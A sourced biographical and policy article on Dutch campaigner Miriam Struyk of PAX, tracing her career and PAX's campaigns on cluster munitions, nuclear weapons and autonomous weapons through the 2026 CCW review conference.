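# Miriam Struyk, humanitarian disarmament campaigner and Director of Programmes at PAX

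## Her career in PAX's own records

Miriam Struyk is a Dutch peace campaigner who worked for more than two decades at PAX, the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands, and became its Director of Programmes. She built up PAX's weapons department, led its programme on autonomous weapons, and argued in public for a ban on them. She also sat on the board of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on such weapons. PAX co-founded the coalition, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (Bosman, van Esterik and de Groot, 2021).

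People outside PAX have written little about her. This account of her posts is based on PAX's own documents: an undated appointment notice, several annual reports and a few short announcements.

### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these systems "killer robots" when they work without meaningful human control. PAX wants the law to require meaningful human control, which means that a person with enough information and time decides on the use of force.

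Much of the argument concerns international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Its rule of distinction requires them to tell fighters from civilians and attack only the fighters. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. An attack that will kill civilians can still be lawful under this second rule, so somebody has to weigh the harm against the gain beforehand. One of the disputes is whether a machine could ever do that.

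Struyk made her name in humanitarian disarmament, which seeks rules on weapons to prevent harm to people. Older arms control mostly aimed to keep the power of rival states in balance. PAX's *Annual Report 2018* states the aim of getting states, companies and others to regulate and significantly reduce the trade in, and use of, "banned and controversial weapons". The main subjects that year were the arms trade, armed drones, nuclear weapons, killer robots and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. PAX did most of this work in international coalitions. It also lobbied banks, insurers and pension funds to stop investing in the makers of certain weapons.

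### From the Balkans to disarmament

PAX grew out of two church-based peace organisations. Pax Christi Netherlands began in 1948 as a section of Pax Christi, an international Catholic movement that arose after the Second World War. In 1966 Pax Christi and the Dutch churches founded the Interchurch Peace Council, or IKV after its Dutch name, to promote dialogue between the churches about peace and to look for political solutions to the arms race. The two later set up a joint organisation to carry out their work. PAX's *Annual Report 2019* dates this to 2006, but a PAX report from a year earlier gives both 2006 and 2007. The joint organisation was called IKV Pax Christi before it became PAX. It runs all the programmes and employs all the staff. In 2019 each parent organisation still nominated half of its Supervisory Board, which oversees the directors.

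In its notice of Struyk's appointment, PAX wrote that she began her career "at PAX in 1996". PAX did not exist until ten years later, so one of its two parent organisations must have hired her, but it is unclear which. PAX often treats its parents' history as its own. For instance, Bosman and colleagues write that "we" organised the biggest protests ever in the Netherlands, in the 1980s.

Her first posting was to the Balkans, after the war in the former Yugoslavia. She later returned to the Netherlands to head the organisation's lobbying, and her interest widened to the southern Caucasus and other conflict areas. PAX put no dates on either job, so its records show only the order of events for the first decade or so of her career.

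In the ten years before the notice, she had created and led the Humanitarian Disarmament department. She supervised specialists who led international coalitions on armed drones, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. PAX also credited her with a leading role in creating the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans those weapons, and said she was still its programme leader on killer robots.

PAX's account of the posts she held is credible, since an employer knows whom it hired and for what, and PAX had no obvious reason to invent a department head. The credit it gives her for the treaty needs more caution. PAX wrote the notice to introduce a new director, an occasion for praise, and gave no details of what she did in the negotiations or the campaign. By its description, she worked on the coalitions as a manager, supervising the specialists who led them. A notice of this kind cannot show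 how much she, the specialists, or allies in other countries contributed to any one result.

PAX's annual reports do not settle it either, because PAX measures results with a method called outcome harvesting, which does not assess individuals' contributions. Programme staff list changes relevant to a project's aims, such as a shift in a government's or company's behaviour, and then explain how PAX and its partners contributed, with whatever evidence they have. In 2018 they listed 179 changes across the organisation and could substantiate a contribution to 142. PAX described its regular monitoring as largely internal, based on assessment by programme staff and their peers, though it also commissioned some outside evaluations. Even the share credited to PAX as a whole therefore rests mostly on its own judgement.

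### Dating the appointment

The notice is undated, but the annual reports narrow down its date. Struyk took over part of Freek Landmeter's job when he left PAX after 15 years. Until 1 May 2017 the board had two members: Jan Gruiters, the general director, who dealt mainly with strategy, and Landmeter, who ran operations. According to PAX, operations covered the peacebuilding programmes, communication, fundraising, finances and organisational development.

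In April 2017 the board decided to appoint two acting directors, one for the peace programmes and fundraising and one for the organisation. PAX reported the decision in its review of 2017 without naming either person. The following year's report lists Struyk among the senior executives, in position from 1 April 2017. It also lists Radboud van Delft, whom PAX had hired as an interim director, as entering his thirteenth month of service on 2 April 2018, so he too started at the beginning of April 2017. Struyk was therefore almost certainly the acting director for programmes and fundraising, about a year before she held a permanent seat on the board.

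Struyk's permanent appointment dates from 2018. Early that year the Supervisory Board approved a board made up of a general director, a director of programmes and a director for the organisation. After a selection procedure that also involved the Works Council, which represents the staff, it appointed Struyk and van Delft to the two new posts. Van Delft started as director on a fixed-term contract on 1 September 2018. In its notice of Struyk's appointment, PAX called her the new director, not the acting one, and listed his post as still "yet to be named". These details suggest that she was appointed in the first eight months of 2018.

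The notice could date from the spring of 2017, since PAX might have left out the word "acting". But it already describes a three-person management, which PAX formally adopted only in 2018. Counting back ten years from 2018 puts the start of the disarmament department at about 2008, within a couple of years of PAX's founding. A 2018 date also means that Struyk kept running the killer robots programme herself during her year as acting director.

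### What the Director of Programmes did

The Supervisory Board wanted one director each for strategy, programmes and organisation. It argued that PAX worked in unpredictable political and financial conditions and needed more capacity at the top, including for lobbying, media work and fundraising. It also argued that a board of three would have better checks and balances, and more continuity when a member left. The directors were fully responsible for managing PAX and answered to the Supervisory Board, so Struyk shared responsibility for decisions that had little to do with disarmament. The directors normally decided by consensus, and the general director had the deciding vote in a tie.

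Her own part of the organisation was also broad. In January 2019 PAX regrouped its staff into six programme teams and eight specialist teams for tasks such as communication, fundraising and personnel. Three of the programme teams covered regions: Africa, the Middle East and Europe. A fourth combined natural resources with Latin America, and the other two worked on the protection of civilians and on humanitarian disarmament.

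In 2018 PAX spent about €1.96 million on humanitarian disarmament, the field in which Struyk had spent the previous decade. This was some 11 per cent of the €17.06 million that went to its own programmes. Community-based security, which includes local peace committees, dialogue between hostile groups and support for activists under repressive governments, took €9.9 million. Under the new structure, nearly every team had two leaders of equal rank, one for content and one for budgets and personnel. From 2019 on, PAX's positions on killer robots came from a team with its own leaders, so a text setting out such a position was not necessarily Struyk's work, even though she was the director above that team.

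For 2019, her second year as permanent director, PAX counted 124 changes to which its projects had contributed substantially. Most were gains in public support for a desired change (about 40 per cent) or in influence over debates and political processes (45 per cent). Changes in policies, laws and norms made up 10 per cent, and the implementation of such changes 6 per cent. PAX regarded the first two kinds of change as preconditions for the other two. This is a reasonable view of how campaigns work, but it also suits an organisation that has to report progress every year.

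The directors also had to manage a shrinking organisation. One Dutch government grant provided 68 per cent of PAX's income in 2018, and the grant's budget was due to fall in each of the next two years. Staff numbers fell from 126.9 full-time equivalents at the end of 2018 to 120.7 a year later, without forced redundancies.

### Between two general directors

Gruiters had led the organisation since January 2000, first as director of Pax Christi's peace work and then through the creation of PAX. He stepped down at his own request on 30 September 2019. Struyk and van Delft, the two remaining board members, took over his responsibilities until 6 January 2020, when Anna Timmerman took office. Timmerman had founded the Dutch branch of Human Rights Watch and been its first director. (In its announcement PAX had given 1 January as her starting date.)

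The arrangement lasted fourteen weeks, and neither of the two received the title of general director. Van Delft filled the formal vacancies that the departure left in the parent bodies, becoming interim director of Pax Christi on 7 October and of IKV on 22 October. Struyk's listed offices for the year were seats on the boards of PAX and of the foundation that manages a building in Utrecht for the Catholic side of the movement. In the winter 2019 issue of its magazine, PAX (2019) printed a column that she signed, in Dutch, as programmes director. Writing from London, she passed on what partners from Sudan and Lebanon had told her about the protest movements in their countries. The interim period is good evidence of her standing inside PAX. There is no sign that she used it to change the organisation's course, which she could hardly have done in fourteen weeks.

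### Leaving the board

PAX named Struyk as Director of Programmes in the management due to start work under Timmerman in January 2020. The organisation chart for that year, in the report by Bosman and colleagues, still includes the post and the same six programme teams, but it lists titles, not names.

By the beginning of 2024 she was no longer a director. PAX's *Annual report 2024* (2026) lists everyone who sat on the board that year: Rolien Sasse, executive director since 1 February 2023, and Martje van Nes, director from 1 September 2022 to 1 May 2024. Struyk's time as a director therefore ended between January 2020 and the end of 2023. The exact date and any later post have not yet been found.

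Van Nes's departure led the Supervisory Board to reduce the number of directors "further", to one. The word implies an earlier cut, which must have been the programmes seat, because the two directors in place at the start of 2024 held the general and organisational posts. Sasse now works with a management team below board level, made up of a Head of Programmes, a Head of Engagement and a Head of Finance and Operations. PAX gave cost and stronger management below the director as its reasons for the reduction. PAX's current *Organization* web page lists Sasse as the only director. On the 2024 chart, humanitarian disarmament no longer has its own team and shares one with the work on business, conflict and human rights.

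## Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in the campaign record

Struyk's best-documented campaign before her work on killer robots was against cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that opens in mid-air and scatters tens or hundreds of small bombs called submunitions. According to PAX's web page *Cluster Munitions*, they can cover an area the size of several football fields and are likely to kill or injure anyone in it, soldier or civilian. Many fail to explode on landing and, like landmines, can kill people years after the war has ended.

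The Dutch air force dropped 173 CBU-87 cluster bombs in NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Each held 202 submunitions, for a total of almost 35,000. IKV Pax Christi, as PAX was then called, calculated from test data that 7.6 per cent of these submunitions failed to explode. At that rate, the Dutch bombs alone would have left about 2,650 live submunitions in the ground.

### From Geneva to Oslo

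States first discussed cluster munitions under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces what followed, though Norway funded the book and Borrie had attended many of the talks. In November 2003, in talks chaired by a Dutch ambassador, CCW members agreed a protocol on clearing up explosives after a war, but it contained no specific rules on cluster munitions. Russia, Pakistan and the United States saw no need for further binding rules, and the discussions stalled.

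That same month campaigners launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague. PAX's parent Pax Christi Netherlands was among the leading groups, and the Dutch government gave it €100,000 for the launch. The foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, opened the meeting and told the campaigners that "the world needs better cluster bombs". The coalition wanted a halt to use, production and trade until the humanitarian problems had been solved, but it was not yet demanding a ban either. Its members disagreed about whether more reliable submunitions would solve those problems.

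The politics changed in 2006 because Belgium banned cluster munitions by national law and Israel fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon. When the CCW's review conference that November again failed to produce treaty negotiations, Norway started a separate process. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states, including the Netherlands, committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether all cluster munitions cause such harm or only some.

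### The Dutch position and the 2008 report

In June 2007 the Netherlands suspended its use of cluster munitions but kept the two types it had in service. The government told parliament that misuse of a weapon was no reason to ban the whole category. At a conference in Vienna that December, Dutch diplomats sought exceptions for self-destructing submunitions, types with a low failure rate, and weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.

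Slijper, Struyk and Boer (2008) replied two months later in *The Devil Is in the Detail*. Frank Slijper was a researcher at the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade; Struyk and Roos Boer were policy officers at IKV Pax Christi. The three asked whether anyone could distinguish acceptable from unacceptable cluster munitions, and why a country that had led earlier talks on landmines was now holding others back.

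Much of their evidence concerned failure rates. Testers had not counted damaged submunitions as duds in a 1995 acceptance test of the CBU-87, and the defence minister conceded that more duds would remain after real use than the test figure suggested. A Norwegian defence research institute, a Norwegian aid group and British explosives experts also found that roughly one in ten submunitions of a self-destructing type Israel had used in Lebanon failed, against the 1 to 2 per cent that manufacturers claimed. Some diplomats and soldiers later objected to the sample size, but by Borrie's account they never produced an adequate counter-argument.

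Slijper and colleagues also rejected the exception for small numbers of submunitions. The Dutch M261 rocket held only nine, but a helicopter's launcher held nineteen rockets, for a total of 171 submunitions. They argued that the government had to prove a type safe in real conditions before asking for an exception, and that it had not done so. They did not show that a safe cluster munition was impossible to build.

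The report quotes Struyk from the press. She complained that the government would not specify how much civilian suffering was justifiable or which types of cluster munitions it considered reliable. She also blamed the consensus rule in Geneva for thirty years of talk without any preventive measure. She said it was good that the Netherlands had joined the Oslo process, but not if it was seeking the lowest common denominator. Slijper conducted most of the report's interviews, and it is unclear who wrote which part.

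The authors made five demands of the government:

- take a clear position of its own in favour of a strong, comprehensive treaty;
- join the majority at the next conference, in Wellington, in opposing exceptions for weapons not proven safe in use;
- speed up the defence ministry's study of acceptable limits;
- withdraw the CBU-87 at once;
- withdraw the M261 as well.

### What states agreed

The final negotiations opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Three days later the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion on cluster munitions. That motion helped move the Dutch position significantly towards a comprehensive ban, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2016), a country profile by the campaign's monitoring project. Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009) reports that 107 states adopted the text. The Netherlands signed in Oslo in December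 2008, and the treaty took effect on 1 August 2010.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring these weapons, or assisting anyone who does. Its members must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten, and help victims. The definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or deactivate itself. The M261 did not meet the conditions for this exemption. The Netherlands later declared that it had destroyed 1,821 of them, along with 297 CBU-87 bombs, so the report's last two demands were met through the treaty.

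### Struyk's share in the treaty

Borrie's history does not support PAX's claim that Struyk played a leading role in creating the convention. He drew on more than 90 interviews, yet she appears in neither his index nor his long list of acknowledgements. Campaigners who appear throughout his account include Thomas Nash, the coalition's coordinator, Richard Moyes of the British group Landmine Action and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. The omission does not prove that she did little, since Borrie called his account selective. But he also noticed that participants tended to see their own efforts as the key to success, which is a reason to be cautious about PAX's claim.

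Documents from the time support a more modest claim. IKV Pax Christi sat on the coalition's steering committee and coordinated its Dutch branch, and Struyk often spoke for it. In 2011 the coalition introduced her as "a CMC leader" and a senior policy adviser. She was clearly a prominent figure in the Dutch campaign, with some standing abroad. If that campaign helped bring about the motion of May 2008, it mattered to the treaty, because the Netherlands had been one of the states pressing for exceptions. However, her own part in the motion is unknown, and she had strong allies in parliament, including Krista van Velzen, a Socialist member who had drafted a bill to ban the weapon a year earlier.

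### Putting the treaty into practice

The treaty's members held their first meeting in November 2010 in Laos, the country worst affected by cluster munitions. Struyk said beforehand in IKV Pax Christi's press release *Snelle uitvoering Conventie over Clustermunitie redt levens* (2010) that a treaty works only if states carry it out vigorously. She wanted an action plan to clear land, support victims, destroy stocks and bring in more states as quickly as possible. Seven countries had already destroyed their stocks, a total of 13.8 million submunitions. The Netherlands had not yet ratified the treaty.

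The Netherlands ratified the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 23 February 2011. In the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Netherlands ratifies cluster bomb ban treaty* (2011), Struyk welcomed the decision and urged the government to make sure that its military allies never used the weapons. The government promised only to discourage its allies from using them, and it held that Dutch troops could still join operations in which an ally might do so. It also restricted the transport of cluster munitions across Dutch territory but exempted NATO allies. The country finished destroying its own stock in February 2012, more than seven years before the deadline.

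### Investment as a form of assistance

Struyk also called for a ban on all investments in producers of cluster munitions. A television documentary in March 2007 had caused an outcry by showing that Dutch financial institutions invested in such companies, and several then stopped. From 2009, IKV Pax Christi and a Belgian partner published yearly research on who was still investing.

They argued that the convention's ban on assistance covers banks that finance producers, because a company cannot produce weapons without money. PAX's *Stop Explosive Investments* adds that it makes no sense to ban a weapon for the harm it does while allowing investment in companies that make it elsewhere. The Dutch government accepted that such investments ran counter to the spirit of the convention, but held that the text did not forbid them and could not be applied to private institutions.

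Parliament called for a ban in 2009, but the finance minister declined to introduce one. Both houses passed further motions in 2011, and the government agreed to a ban in 2012. Since 1 January 2013, a decree on financial markets has barred Dutch financial institutions from directly supporting companies that make, sell or distribute cluster munitions. The minister justified the ban by the weapon's humanitarian impact. The campaigners got most of the policy they wanted, although the government had not accepted their legal argument.

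The ban also covers only direct investments, whereas Struyk demanded an end to "all investments". The Council of State, which advises on legislation, considered its effect limited because it applied only to Dutch institutions. PAX counts ten countries with laws against investment and thirty more that regard it as prohibited, but not all of them go as far as PAX. Stop Explosive Investments (2014) collected statements including one from Colombia that referred to investment by governments and one from a Canadian senator that referred to investors who knew and intended that their money would assist production.

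### Military need and the war in Ukraine

In 2008 the Dutch government wanted to keep cluster munitions to deny an enemy the use of infrastructure and to protect troops in danger. A Christian Democrat member of parliament thought they could even save lives when used against runways. Slijper and colleagues replied that he had given no example of a successful past operation and had not explained why another type of bomb would not work better.

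Some campaigners went further and argued that even a cluster munition without duds would be unlawful, because it strikes a whole area without distinguishing between soldiers and civilians. Petrova (2018) concluded in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns succeeded by holding armies to the existing principles of the laws of war. She rejected the view that states ban only weapons with no military use.

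Ukraine is a harder case because the weapons help a country defend itself against invasion. When the United States planned to send Ukraine artillery shells with submunitions, PAX said that it supported the country's struggle but rejected the use of cluster munitions in it. On this view, the danger to civilians, which can last for decades, outweighs any advantage the shells bring. The Dutch government was more guarded in 2023. It discouraged all use but pointed out that Ukraine was defending itself against Russian aggression.

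The treaty has come under strain. *Cluster Munitions*, an undated page from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, puts the number of signatories at 123. But Lithuania withdrew in 2025, and PAX's *The law of war under pressure* describes large-scale Russian use and American deliveries to Ukraine. None of these three countries is a member. In 2008 Slijper and colleagues had expected most states outside the treaty to respect the ban anyway, as they had with landmines. The war in Ukraine has badly weakened that expectation, and five EU countries are now leaving the landmine treaty too. PAX wants the Netherlands to put diplomatic pressure on states that leave or violate either treaty.

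### The nuclear weapons team

Specialists in the department Struyk led did most of PAX's nuclear work. Susi Snyder, an American campaigner, came in 2010 to manage the nuclear disarmament programme and built a team of four, later six. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Susi Snyder* (2022), she described the aim as applying the lessons of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns to nuclear weapons. Van Velzen joined PAX after leaving parliament and brought her political contacts.

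Snyder was also a principal author of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports that identify the companies producing nuclear weapons and the banks, insurers and pension funds that finance them. The method resembles that of the earlier research on cluster munitions. The hope is that companies will give up nuclear work if they lose investors over it. According to Snyder, nuclear work made up only 3.5 per cent of turnover at BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, which suggests that some producers could afford to give it up.

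The team's largest public campaign was a citizens' initiative, a petition that obliges the Dutch parliament to consider a subject if enough people sign. PAX ran it with the Dutch Red Cross and ASN Bank. Volunteers went to places such as festivals and stations and collected about 60,000 signatures, of which about 46,000 were valid. Snyder kept the question simple, asking people whether nuclear weapons were good or bad, because she thought technical debate shut the public out. She credited van Velzen and Selma van Oostwaard for the initiative but stressed that neither had worked alone.

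Parliament debated the initiative in 2016 and pressed the government to take part in international talks on a ban. The Netherlands became the only NATO member to join the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use these weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, arguing that the treaty was incompatible with its NATO obligations. The campaigners had helped bring their government to the negotiations but could not change its policy. Snyder called the treaty a great achievement but would not call the work a success while nuclear weapons still existed.

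## How PAX came to campaign against autonomous weapons

PAX came to autonomous weapons through its interest in drones. In May 2011 IKV Pax Christi published *Onbemand maakt onbemind?* by Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg, a report on the debate about drones and robots in warfare. The title, roughly "Does unmanned mean unloved?", plays on a Dutch proverb, "unknown, unloved". In *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar*, Struyk and Ekelhof (2013) wrote that the organisation had used the report to warn against autonomous weapons. They also cited it for the point that manufacturers saw a large market for machines with more autonomous functions, because such machines need fewer people to run them.

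Work on drones did not have to lead to a campaign about autonomy, because a person still controls a drone. But human control of weapons was already weakening. By 2013, the operators of some weapon systems had only a few seconds to veto an attack, and with other systems people only programmed an area of operation in advance.

Other Dutch institutions soon took a similar view. In its 2012 book *Overal Robots*, the Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, urged the government to seek an international ban on autonomous armed robots. In March 2013 Clingendael, a foreign policy institute, published a paper that rejected such robots altogether. Neither was a peace group, so the demand for a ban became harder to dismiss as a pacifist cause.

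Two documents from November 2012 framed the international debate. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with international humanitarian law and human rights law. In the other, the US Department of Defense called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not rule such weapons out.

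### Founding the campaign

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London in April 2013. PAX was one of several founders, although it has sometimes written that it founded the campaign. In PAX's fuller accounts, Struyk and Ekelhof wrote that IKV Pax Christi had set up the campaign with other organisations, and the undated web page *Killer Robots* describes a joint effort by international groups. Both give 2013, the year of the public launch, as the founding date.

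The campaign set out to stop the development, production and use of killer robots. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate and one of the campaign's early advocates, told a parliamentary briefing in London that such weapons would cross a fundamental moral line. Noel Sharkey, an expert on artificial intelligence who chaired a committee of specialists on robot arms control, spoke there about the technical limits.

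In its campaign against cluster munitions, Struyk's organisation had been able to cite failure rates and civilian deaths after past wars. Now it was asking governments to ban weapons that, as Struyk and Ekelhof conceded, most probably did not exist yet. As a precedent, they cited the 1995 agreement by CCW members to ban blinding laser weapons, though they admitted that it was one of the few cases in which states had acted in time.

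The coalition has since grown to more than 200 organisations in over 60 countries, by PAX's count, and now calls itself Stop Killer Robots.

### Struyk's part and the interfaith letter

Struyk was on the campaign's board by November 2013. On 15 May 2014 she presented *Deadly Decisions*, a new PAX report with eight objections to killer robots, at a side event for delegates during the CCW's official talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. She still led PAX's programme on autonomous weapons when she became a director in 2018.

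Struyk therefore had a leading role in PAX and in the coalition for about five years. Her work on the board is less clear. The documents do not show that she started PAX's work on autonomous weapons, and Oudes and Zwijnenburg wrote the first report. Daan Kayser now leads PAX's project on the subject.

PAX also started an interfaith letter against killer robots for religious leaders and faith-based groups to sign. In her speech in *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*, Struyk (2014) reported positive reactions from several bishops, including Desmond Tutu, and from Quakers and Islamic groups. PAX planned to collect as many signatures as possible over the following months. Struyk did not say who had thought of the letter.

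The letter suited PAX, which was formed from two church-based organisations. The World Council of Churches had already recommended that governments support a pre-emptive ban, and the Holy See had raised moral objections at the CCW in 2013, so PAX was organising an existing concern among religious bodies. There is no evidence that the letter changed any government's position.

### The first government responses

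States first debated autonomous weapons internationally on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report that called for a worldwide moratorium on developing, producing, testing, trading and using them. According to Struyk and Ekelhof, 24 states and three regional organisations, including the European Union, expressed interest and concern. All the states wanted further discussion, several supported a moratorium or a ban, and only the United Kingdom opposed a complete ban.

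The two authors found this agreement striking. However, asking for more discussion commits a government to little, and the debate did not settle where that discussion should take place. Britain's position also contained a tension that recurred in later talks. Members of its parliament held that weapons must always be under human control, while a defence ministry document stated that an attack without human intervention could still be lawful.

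The CCW took up the subject at a meeting in 2014. Several governments shared the campaigners' moral concerns. Ecuador asked how machines could replace soldiers who feel compassion, and Switzerland saw ethical problems in letting machines decide who lives and dies. Struyk welcomed the meeting's session on ethics, which she said was unusual in disarmament forums. She hoped the talks would lead to negotiations and eventually a ban.

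### Dutch policy

The Netherlands was not a member of the Human Rights Council in 2013 and did not speak in the debate. It also had no policy on autonomous weapons. Defence minister Hans Hillen had said in 2012 that robots would never take over the soldier's task and that his ministry was trying to develop its policy further. His successor, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, said that two Dutch research institutes were studying autonomous systems on their own initiative and that the armed forces used only unarmed, remotely controlled vehicles.

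Struyk and Ekelhof doubted that this account was complete. In a 2012 overview of equipment projects, the ministry had written that Dutch fire support did not always meet the demands of modern conflicts, such as the need for weapons that function independently. A government working group also expected fully autonomous systems to appear on the battlefield. In July 2013 the government's advisers on international law acknowledged that armed drones might one day operate autonomously, but they left the matter out of their advice. Struyk and Ekelhof wanted the government to develop a policy soon, before the weapons arrived.

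Dutch forces already had weapons that could operate largely automatically. The navy had used Goalkeeper, a Dutch-designed defence against missiles, since the 1980s. The Patriot air defence system could track targets, tell friend from foe and direct an attack automatically. Struyk and Ekelhof did not count these as killer robots, because they performed a fixed task in a limited space and a person could still intervene. Their definition excluded the country's existing air defences, which made a ban easier for a Dutch government to consider. It also meant that any treaty would need a workable distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons.

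In 2016 the Dutch government accepted meaningful human control as its standard but declined to support a moratorium. The Netherlands later chaired the CCW's group of experts on autonomous weapons, which made it responsible for the draft text. However, a chair has to find wording that opponents can accept and cannot simply press for the strongest rules.

### Research on companies

PAX also surveyed the companies whose technology might end up in autonomous weapons. Its best-known survey, *Don't Be Evil?* (2019), was written by Kayser, two colleagues and Frank Slijper, Struyk's co-author on cluster munitions.

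PAX ranked 50 technology companies from 12 countries by whether they were developing relevant technology, worked on military projects, and had promised not to contribute to autonomous weapons. It rated 21 companies "high concern", 22 "medium concern" and seven "best practice". A "high concern" rating meant that a company had relevant technology and military work but had not clearly committed to stay out of autonomous weapons, not that it was building them.

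The method resembles PAX's lists of banks that financed cluster munitions, but the task is harder because submunitions have only one use, while software that recognises objects for a civilian robot may also help a weapon find a target. PAX therefore asks technology companies to adopt policies that keep their products from contributing to killer robots, even unintentionally. This leaves much of the work to the companies, which may not know how a customer will use a product.

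Another PAX report, *Increasing Complexity*, covers artificial intelligence, automatic target recognition and swarms (groups of weapons that operate together). It discusses how people can keep meaningful control as such functions spread.

### From a ban to two kinds of rules

PAX's demands have become more detailed as the weapons have come closer to use. It still wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, but it now also wants rules that keep the use of other autonomous weapons within legal and ethical limits. It is concerned that once such a weapon is active, the user does not know exactly where or when it will strike.

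PAX gives the example of the Kargu, a weapon used in Libya. A UN report stated that the weapons there had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. PAX also refers to the war in Ukraine, where autonomy and the use of loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, have increased. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely. The campaign can no longer present itself as purely preventive, as it could in 2013.

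### The draft text

In 2023 the CCW's members told their group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate required consensus and left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair revised a draft, the "rolling text", from one session to the next.

Support for the text grew quickly. At the end of 2025, 46 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session and four more at the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these 76 states, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. Automated Decision Research is the campaign's monitoring project, so it has an interest in showing that support is growing, but it bases its count on states' own statements.

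On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that the 128 countries had agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The expert group's mandate was ending, and the CCW's review conference in November was to decide what to do next.

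### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted binding rules within a year.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that delegates got around Russia's veto by meeting informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. In the last hours, several supporters of firm rules, including Brazil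 and Austria, softened their positions because they feared ending up with nothing.

The delegates reached a deal before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Over the next two years they are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, pointed out that the decision avoids the word "negotiate". He said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped at Russia's insistence.

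The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The decision moves the talks from possible elements of an instrument towards an actual instrument, but it does not commit anyone to binding rules, which were the campaigners' main demand.

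### Who opposes a treaty

The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats also mentioned the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. In September, Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, had counted India among the main opponents of negotiations.

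Several of these countries develop such weapons. According to the Associated Press, Russia and the United States want more freedom to do so, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. New prohibitions also face a legal objection. Britain's defence ministry argued years ago that an attack without human intervention can be lawful, and if that is right, an outright ban on the weapon is harder to justify. Campaigners reply that a machine cannot make the judgements the law requires.

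A minority of states oppose a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Automated Decision Research had earlier recorded 130 supporters worldwide, but that figure includes states outside the CCW and covers all statements since its monitoring began.

The UN General Assembly is a wider forum, and no single state has a veto there. In 2024 it adopted a resolution that set up informal consultations open to all members. In 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions do not bind states, and a government can vote for one while opposing a treaty. PAX values them mainly as a source of pressure.

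### Consensus or a separate process

The strongest reason to stay in the CCW is that the main military powers belong to it. A treaty they accepted would cover the countries most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. The drawback is the consensus rule, which Russia used in November to dilute the text.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate among themselves, as governments did on cluster munitions in the Oslo process. That process quickly produced a strong ban, but Russia and the United States did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind its members and might put pressure on other states, but it could not legally oblige the leading developers to stop. This is a serious objection for states that face a heavily armed neighbour.

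The timing also differs. The Oslo process followed an outright failure in the CCW, but the 2026 conference agreed on something, which gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. He thinks whether they leave will depend on what the next two years of talks produce and whether the majority has the political will to move.

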